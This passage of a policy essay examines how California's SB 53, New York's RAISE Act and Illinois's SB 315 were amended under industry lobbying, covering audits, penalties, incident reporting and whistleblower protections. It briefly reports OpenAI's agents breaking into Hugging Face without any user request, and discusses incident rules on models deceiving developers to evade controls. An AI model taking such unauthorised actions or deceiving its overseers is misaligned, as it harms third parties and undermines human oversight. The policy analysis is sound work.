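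On 29 August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critic's essay on OpenAI's lobbying. The 5 September version contained more cuts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the amended bill on 11 September. Its paper for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025), states that the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the text after the July hearing with the final text and shows what the trade associations had asked for in letters the committee quotes.

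| Subject | After the July hearing | Trade associations' request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | Not mentioned | None |
| Assessments of internal use | Published online | Less specific disclosure generally | Summary filed confidentially with the state, normally every three months |
| Description of tests and safeguards | "In specific detail" | More general | How the developer "approaches" ten topics |
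| Report on a new model | Results, and reasons for releasing it | A high-level summary in existing documents | Summaries, which may form part of existing documents |
| False statements | Banned if material | Banned only if intentional or reckless | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Updating the law's scope | Attorney General, by regulation | No unchecked power for the Attorney General | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides |
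| Contractors who report risks | Protected as employees | Protected, but not classed as employees | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | Proportionate penalties and 60 days to fix a breach | $1 million, with no period to fix a breach |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | Cover models by risk, not by the developer's size | $500 million |

The associations got much of what they asked for on disclosure and definitions, and in two places they got more. Their July letter had proposed a new category of "covered person" that would have protected contractors as well as employees. The final text drops contractors, so the law does not protect an outside tester whom a developer hires to look for dangerous behaviour. The final text also drops audits, which the letters did not mention, perhaps because the legislature added them only after the associations had written in July. Somebody else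 may have asked for the removal, or the associations may have asked for it in private.

Dropping the audits removed most of the "verify" from the working group's formula. The final law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the leaders of the working group accurately said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

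The change to internal-use assessments is easier to defend. A detailed account of how a model behaves inside a company may reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use, and a confidential filing at least gives officials a summary. But outsiders can no longer compare what different companies find, and the value of the filing depends on whether the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters, has staff who can read it critically. The associations still objected in September, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and worrying that criminals or foreign governments might get hold of the reports.

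The legislature also narrowed what counts as an incident, which may matter more than the deadline. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final text requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The state may therefore not hear about stolen weights while there is still time to prevent a catastrophe. The 24-hour rule does not help, because it applies only to events that already count as incidents. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably not have counted as an incident either, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

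The evidence that lobbying changed the text is stronger for SB 53 than for SB 1047, because the committee gave the opposition's concerns as the reason for the changes, though it did not say which opponents influenced it. Some of the cuts may have come from the governor's office, since Newsom could have vetoed the bill and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation".

### Anthropic's endorsement

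Anthropic was not on the committee's July list of supporters. It endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the new version, and wrote to the legislature in support. It was the only major frontier developer to register a position with the committee.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. It would have preferred a federal law, but thought that powerful AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to reach agreement. It preferred the bill's reliance on disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also thought that, without the law, competition would give developers of increasingly powerful models growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

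The third reason is the strongest, and it fits Anthropic's interests as well as the public's. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the law would require little new work from it and would make rivals that did less take on the same work. The argument can still be right, because a careful company is at a disadvantage if its competitors can save time and money by being careless, and a common rule is the usual remedy. But Anthropic's support is weak evidence of how demanding the law is.

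Anthropic also said that the law's threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. The legislature had just removed provisions that would have partly addressed the last two points. Anthropic had evidently read the narrowed text, since it described the internal-use filings as confidential, but it did not criticise the cuts or mention the audits.

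Anthropic's position on updating the law differed from that of the trade associations, which had resisted the Attorney General's power to change the law's scope. It also differed from Anthropic's position in 2024, when the company was wary of regulators' discretion. Anthropic now asked for a regulator with more room to act, but only after the legislature had chosen a law that gave regulators almost none.

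### OpenAI asks California to accept other regimes

OpenAI instead asked for deemed compliance. On 11 August, while the bill was in the Assembly, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) did not name SB 53 but discussed requirements "being contemplated in California". Lehane asked California to treat a developer as meeting the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a similar framework, or had entered into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

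Lehane reached this request in several steps.

1. California should avoid rules that duplicate or contradict those of similar democratic governments.
2. The EU Code already creates requirements like many of those that California was considering, and OpenAI had announced that it would sign.
3. OpenAI had also committed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, on testing its models' capabilities in areas that affect national security.
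4. Federal and European bodies can carry out reviews that a state cannot, including tests that need secret information.
5. A state that cares about safety should therefore reward developers for working with those bodies.

Lehane added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. He also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that many people blame for making it hard to build housing. The next day OpenAI (2025) published the letter with a post that gave more weight to national rules. In the post, OpenAI warned of a patchwork drawn from about 1,000 state bills and mentioned the federal agreement before the EU Code.

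Some of this is reasonable. Two regimes that require the same information in different formats waste effort that a safety team could use better, and California has no access to classified knowledge about weapons. But SB 53 required developers to publish their plans, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It did not require the state to test any model, and a state can impose these rules without classified information.

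The request also went well beyond removing duplication. *The Safe Harbor Trap* distinguishes harmonisation, in which governments align definitions and paperwork but keep their own enforcement powers, from substitution, in which meeting one set of rules cancels the other. Lehane used the language of harmonisation to ask for substitution. The essay is hostile and attributes some wording to him that is not in his letter, but the distinction fits what he wrote.

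Its other objections are that the two alternatives would have replaced little of what SB 53 requires. California could not enforce CAISI's agreements, which are voluntary and cover particular tests whose results may be classified. The EU Code is also voluntary, so California would have relied on a promise, while the EU could still enforce the AI Act. The Code also requires developers to publish less than SB 53 does, though Wiener's office noted that SB 53's disclosures are less detailed.

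Under Lehane's proposal, a developer that signed the Code and then ignored it would still have counted as compliant in California, and could have offered Californians a model that it kept out of Europe. The Commission could not impose penalties until August 2026, so for the first year nobody could have fined a signatory under either regime. OpenAI would have qualified at once, since by its own account it had both signed the Code and made the federal commitment. The proposal would therefore have added no duty for OpenAI, so the company needed a better justification for it than consistency.

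The legislature accepted a much smaller version of the idea. The final text lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as an alternative to California's requirements. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal rule must be equivalent to the bill or stricter, and must be intended to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The provision appears among the rules on incidents, and the committee thought it could lead to a national standard for reporting them.

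SB 53 does not treat the EU Code this way, nor a testing agreement with CAISI on its own. The law requires a developer's framework to explain how it takes account of international standards, so the developer can describe its use of the Code there, but this does not exempt it from anything. The July text had no clause on equivalent federal rules, so legislators added it either shortly before Lehane wrote or at some point afterward. Letters from other companies or the governor's office could equally explain the addition.

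### Google and Meta

Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear among the registered supporters or opponents in July or September. All three had openly opposed SB 1047. They may have found the new bill tolerable, been content to leave the argument to trade associations, or made their case in private.

The associations' letters don't reliably show what any one company wanted. In a July letter, the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce included a heading on "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and warned the legislature not to give some companies an advantage over others, which suggests that its members disagreed. One of its demands resembles Meta's complaint about SB 1047. The coalition wanted the bill to state that a developer is not responsible for versions of its model that others have modified, which matters most to companies that publish their models' weights. The final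 text has no such general rule, though it excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

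The law defines two levels of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the same developer. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The trade associations objected to the revenue test because a small company can build a dangerous model, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The working group had given the same example. The legislature preferred to spare smaller companies but recorded in its findings that it might need to cover them later.

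SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a person directs the model step by step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

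**Frameworks.** A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics:

- how it uses national and international standards and industry best practice
- its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it tests for them
- its safeguards
- how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
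- how it updates the framework
- how it protects unreleased weights against theft
- how it identifies and responds to incidents
- the internal governance that makes all this happen
- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round the company's oversight

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

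Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. Developers can meet these requirements with the reports they already publish alongside their models.

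All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and may amend the report later. Besides the injuries already described, incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first. Members of the public can also report incidents.

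**Whistleblowers.** The law protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial" danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on what the company is doing about it. An employee in a safety role who saw a release go ahead without the approval that the company's framework required, as Kokotajlo alleged happened in 2022, could now report it as a violation. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblowing laws.

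**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue under the law, for up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework. The state can sue before anyone has been harmed, a power that the legislature had mostly removed from SB 1047. The law creates no new liability for harm caused by a model.

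### Content and honesty

Most of the law requires developers to be open and honest about their practices. They must publish their framework, explain changes to it, summarise test results and report incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. They must also describe and justify any redactions, which are allowed only when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

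The clauses on content are fewer and weaker. A framework must discuss the ten topics, but the bill does not dictate its conclusions. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and asks developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must then comply with their frameworks, so whatever they chose to write has legal force.

Suppose a developer decides that its strongest safeguards against biological weapons will apply only to a model that can produce a weapon without human help. Having defined a threshold, as the law requires, it could release a model that gives novices a great deal of assistance without violating SB 53, as long as it tested the model as promised and reported the results truthfully. It would break the law if it claimed to have run tests that it had not, or if it skipped the safeguards for a model that crossed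 the threshold. A rival with a much lower threshold and a much safer model could face a penalty for missing one of its own more ambitious commitments.

Publication is supposed to discourage weak frameworks. The working group argued that companies have stronger reasons to adopt good practice when outsiders can see who falls short, and a developer with an absurd threshold would certainly attract criticism. In 2024, Amodei questioned whether criticism would be enough. SB 53 is stronger than the transparency-only law he warned about because it also penalises companies for breaking their promises, but it doesn't use liability to make them write serious frameworks.

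A developer can also lower its own standards. If a new model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the company can rewrite the framework, release the model under the new version, and publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law only prevents the company from doing this quietly, which was the danger that Anthropic emphasised. The state has much less flexibility. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them, and no official can raise the requirements for a framework.

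The low maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, weakens the duty to comply. That is less than a day's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and minutes or hours of revenue for the largest developers. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm carries out its plan only while doing so costs less than the expected penalty. Delaying a major release by a week would cost most of these companies far more than $1 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by the Attorney General would embarrass a company that sells itself as responsible, but a developer that cares little about its reputation for safety has much less to lose.

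## 2025 to 2026: New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI models, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was much stricter than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after its sponsors had agreed to replace nearly all of the text, mostly with language from SB 53. The bill's opponents, who had failed to stop it in the legislature, got much of what they wanted from the governor.

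### What the legislature passed in June 2025

Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member with a master's degree in computer science, and state Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bores showed drafts to the leading AI companies before he introduced the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said that some offered "very substantive engagement", while venture capital groups in California declined to discuss the wording and later spent money trying to defeat the bill.

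The bill lost several provisions before it passed. As introduced in March, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. It capped penalties at 5% of a developer's spending on computing power for its frontier models, and at 15% for later violations. By June, the bill no longer included the audits or the whistleblower section, and fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million had replaced the percentages. The fixed maximums were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on that computing power. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, attributes the loss of the audits and the whistleblower section to Hochul's amendments, but the bill that reached her already lacked both.

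The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. Like SB 1047, it required them to write, publish and implement a safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to contain protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

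A developer also could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text did not limit this ban to risks found by a company's own tests, though Transformer described it that way. The Attorney General could have argued that a model was too dangerous even if the company's tests had cleared it. "Deploy" also included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing or legal compliance.

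Developers had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General and the state's emergency services division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. An event could count even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

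The bill therefore required both a management process and an outcome, as SB 1047 had. Unlike the final version of SB 1047, it let the Attorney General seek penalties for any violation, even without harm or imminent risk.

### How a New York governor can rewrite a bill

Governors of both California and New York can influence a bill by threatening to veto it, but New York's governor can also renegotiate it after the legislature has voted. By long custom, the legislature holds a passed bill until the governor asks for it. This lets her leave a controversial bill until the end of the year, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation for businesses. She may then offer a chapter amendment, in which she signs the bill as passed and legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill in the new year with the changes she wants. The promise is not legally binding, but no legislature has risked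 breaking it.

Chapter amendments originally corrected technical mistakes. Bragg and Mellins (2024) found in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* that Governor Andrew Cuomo turned the amendments into a way to change policy, and that Hochul went further. She had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice Cuomo's rate. Only the governor, legislative leaders, their staff and the bill's sponsors take part in the talks, which often end around Christmas, when few people are paying attention.

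The LLC Transparency Act shows how much a bill can change. It would have created a public database of the owners of limited liability companies. After property lobbyists warned of identity theft, Hochul's office got public access removed, so that only law enforcement and regulators would see the names. Reinvent Albany, an open-government group that had supported the bill, said it would have preferred a veto. Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the bill's sponsor, thought an amendment was better because legislators can return to the subject later.

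Reinvent Albany observes in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) that the people who influence these amendments are typically those lobbying for or against the bill. Lall argued that in Basel the advantage went to whoever reached the regulators first. In New York, however, lobbyists who lose the public debate over a bill can still win the later private debate over its amendments, and they had six months to do so with the RAISE Act.

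### Who lobbied, and with what money

The technology trade associations NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress told her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and any demonstrated urgency. In November, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that NetChoice and another group, the American Innovators Network, were pressing her to reject the bill after failing to stop it in the legislature.

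Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm, backed the American Innovators Network. According to Transformer, state records show that the network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One firm promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, and these ads appeared more than 6 million times. It spent between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads, some of which supplied a form letter to send to the governor. The contracts and some of the ads also concerned other bills, so not all of this money went on the RAISE Act. The figures leave out ads on X, which does not publish what advertisers spend.

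The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, began running its own advertisements on 23 November, according to a repost of The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. In them, the Alliance warned that the bill would slow an industry "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs". Its members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. The Verge asked these and other member universities whether they knew they were part of an advertising campaign, and none replied.

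The AI Alliance argued in more detail on its campaign page that a company that publishes its model's weights cannot foresee or prevent every misuse, so it could not tell in advance whether a court would find the risk "unreasonable". This was a fair concern about the release ban, and no amount of testing would have removed it. But the bill held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm was both foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

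Other claims on the page were weaker. The Alliance wrote that the bill had no exception for research and development, although the bill exempted the training and testing of models. It also called the 72-hour deadline infeasible for open models because their developers could not monitor misuse, but the deadline started only when a developer learned of an incident or had reasonable grounds to believe one had occurred.

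These groups spent little compared with the money raised by Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections). Silicon Valley investors and executives promised it more than $100 million when it began in 2025, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. By February 2026 it had raised more than $125 million and had $70 million in hand, according to a press report reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2026). Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. An offshoot, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*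 (2025).

When Bores ran for the Manhattan congressional seat Jerry Nadler was giving up, the super PAC Leading the Future campaigned against him over his sponsorship of the RAISE Act. He used the attack to raise money, and told CNBC, whose report Newsio (2025) reposted, that opponents who feared regulators with knowledge of their industry were "telling on themselves". The super PAC's first advertisements against him appeared in the second week of December, many months before the primary and in the same week that Hochul sent legislators her changes. The advertisements claimed that the RAISE Act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules".

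Legislators received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them in favour, according to the *San Francisco Public Press* (2026). Labour groups, start-ups and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed it. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a dinner that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election. The *Public Press*, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with the help of Conway and Julie Samuels, who runs the trade association Tech:NYC. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Because both sides helped to fund her campaign, the donations alone cannot explain her choice.

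### Hochul's proposal and the compromise

Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with the text of SB 53, almost word for word, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, which cited sources who had read her changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* confirmed this and reported that AI companies and start-ups had been asking for a bill closer to California's. The proposal removed the release ban, used revenue to determine which companies it covered, gave them 15 days to report an incident and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million.

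One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had frightened the governor. But Lapowsky also reported that Tech:NYC, the local trade association, had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences, which suggests that fear of the super PAC was not the whole explanation. She may have wanted one standard for both states for its own sake. President Trump had said that week that he would sign an executive order against state AI laws, and a law that another large state had already adopted would be easier to defend.

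The sponsors refused the first offer, and negotiations stalled for a time. They then won back several points, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The 72-hour deadline was restored, frameworks would have to describe in detail how a developer "handles" each risk, and a new state office would oversee the law. The sponsors did not win back the release ban or the test based on computing costs. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view on that".

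Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The new text is more specific about what a framework must discuss, but it removes the bill's vague standard for how safe a model must be and does not set another.

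OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that both companies thought similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single national standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". These statements came after Hochul had agreed to the rewrite, so they don't show that either company accepted the June text. The super PAC Leading the Future, by contrast, had attacked the bill, claiming it would help China win the race for AI leadership. OpenAI's president, Brockman, is a donor to the super PAC, but that does not make its advertisements OpenAI's policy. Tech:NYC also thanked the governor and praised the coordination between the states.

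### The June text and the amended act

Sponsors introduced the second bill in early January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate (2026) text repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended act | Same as SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Yes |
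| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later training | Yes |
| Harm to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Yes |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Yes |
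| Safety document | Protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Detailed account of how the developer handles ten topics | Nearly |
| Stolen weights | Report if there is evidence of increased risk | Report if death or injury results | Yes |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | No, 15 days instead of 72 hours |
| Report with each new model | None | Required | Yes |
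| Whistleblower protection | None | None | No, California has it |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | No, $1 million each time |
| Oversight | Attorney General and emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules | No |

The revenue test leaves out companies that spend heavily on training before they sell much. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Such companies must still publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but the amended act provides for civil penalties only when a large developer breaks these rules, so a smaller one could ignore them with little consequence.

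Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. Lapowsky's sources said that the June text covered distilled models to reach companies like China's DeepSeek, and that Hochul had "let China off the hook". The text only partly supports them. A distilled model could count as a frontier model if its training cost more than $5 million, but the bill covered its developer only if the developer had spent $100 million in total on frontier models. DeepSeek might well have spent less than that. The text better supports the AI Alliance's complaint that the bill would miss smaller foreign developers.

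Removing the release ban changes what the state can do about a weak framework. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have argued that a protocol with a far too high threshold did not appropriately reduce the risk, and asked a court for an injunction. The amended act, like SB 53, lets the developer set the threshold, and its enforcement section provides for monetary penalties but does not mention injunctions.

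The new definition of an incident undoes much of the benefit of the short deadline. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Gounardes had deliberately left this limit out of his own bill because he considered it a dangerous flaw in California's law. The San Francisco Public Press's description of the amended rule as reporting after a disaster is nearly right, though a model's deception of its developer can still count before anyone is hurt, as in California.

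In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which no user had asked them to do. Under the June text, OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the intrusion within 72 hours if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended definition, like SB 53's, probably doesn't cover the intrusion.

Even the original penalties were modest for the largest companies. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10 million in about a week and $30 million in about three weeks.

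### How far New York went beyond California

Both sponsors claimed victory. Bores said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the act the strongest law in the country. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes lists the protections that California lacks, including faster incident reporting, a duty to report when a developer only reasonably believes an incident has occurred, wider sharing of reports within government, and the new office.

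The office is the most important of these. It can make rules to implement the act, and it may consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers file their frameworks with it or provide more information after an incident. It can therefore fill gaps in disclosure as the technology changes without waiting for the legislature, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions. Anthropic had asked for regulators with this kind of flexibility when it endorsed SB 53. But nothing in the act expressly lets the office decide how dangerous a model may be or stop its release.

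New York also put the office inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Cooley notes that the department has experience receiving reports of cyberattacks from the companies it oversees. Large developers must each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. Every two years, they must also file a statement of who owns them, and a developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the act gives no grounds for refusing a statement. The fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year.

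California still has stronger protections for whistleblowers, whose reports are one of the few ways a state can learn of a breach like the one Kokotajlo alleged.

Large developers already had to publish frameworks for California, so much of the New York act adds little work for them. Lapowsky pointed out that the main effect of copying SB 53 would be to let a second Attorney General punish violations. Having a second office has some value, because the two may have different priorities and a developer could face penalties in both states for a breach. New York's law may also be easier to defend in court, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this limit could help the law survive a claim that it interferes with trade between states.

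The sponsors' claim is therefore true of reporting and oversight, but the enacted law is much closer to California's than to the bill they wrote. Gounardes said in January that he was happy with the outcome but did not consider the discussion over.

### When the act takes effect

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some early accounts gave a date in the spring of 2026 because the June text was to apply from the ninetieth day after it became law. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, counted ninety days from Governor Hochul's signature. The amendment's later date gave developers nine more months in which California's was the only state law of this kind in force.

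The legislature's ninety-day deadline was 19 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the second chamber approved the amendment on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. The June text, including its release ban, therefore appears to have been law in New York for about eight days.

In November 2026 the state opened a website where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT. A spokesperson would not say how the state would act against a developer that failed to register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws, and that the department has set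 quarterly deadlines for developers' summaries of the risks from internal use.

Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The centre could supply some of the outside checking lost when the legislature removed audits in 2025. But the act does not require developers to give it access to their models, so the centre may have to rely on their cooperation or on any new rules DIGIT makes.

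## 2026: developers ask for audits, monitoring and a national law

California and New York removed requirements for outside audits from their bills before passing them. Illinois kept them in the law it enacted in July 2026, with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the next two months, OpenAI also asked California to regulate models still in training and Congress to pass mandatory national rules. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 without proposing any binding duty in its place.

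### Two rival bills in Illinois

Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic were on opposite sides in Illinois. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported in April that OpenAI was backing SB 3444. The bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion of damage, even by helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. The shield would have applied only if the developer had a public safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill had no means of enforcing the plan.

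SB 3444, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, would also treat a developer with a similar safety protocol as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice or made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had proposed this idea to Governor Newsom in 2025.

Anthropic's 2024 proposal for SB 1047 had also let developers decide what went into their safety plans, but a weak plan would have exposed them to liability, whereas under SB 3444 having a plan would have protected them. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when it does something highly dangerous, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI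 said that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, but in its quoted remarks it did not explain why immunity from lawsuits would make a developer more careful.

Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261 instead. That bill would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

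The legislature passed a third bill, SB 315. It has no liability shield, and under the version the Senate passed, its duties do not relieve anyone of obligations under other laws. The Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

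Most of SB 315 will be familiar to developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as sharing a template. Illinois took the ten topics of a safety framework, the definition of an incident and the $500 million revenue threshold from California. It also adopted New York's 72-hour incident-reporting deadline and its maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

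The audits are new. The Senate's version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how they work.

1. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that it reads them on site and can restrict note-taking.
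3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company skips the audit. It is also a violation for a company to break its own framework, so the audit report it pays for could be used as evidence against it.

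It is less clear how much the state will see. In the Senate's version, officials receive a redacted copy, and if they ask for access, the developer may still redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the signed act as giving the state full reports. If the Senate's wording survived, a private auditor could know more about a developer than the regulator.

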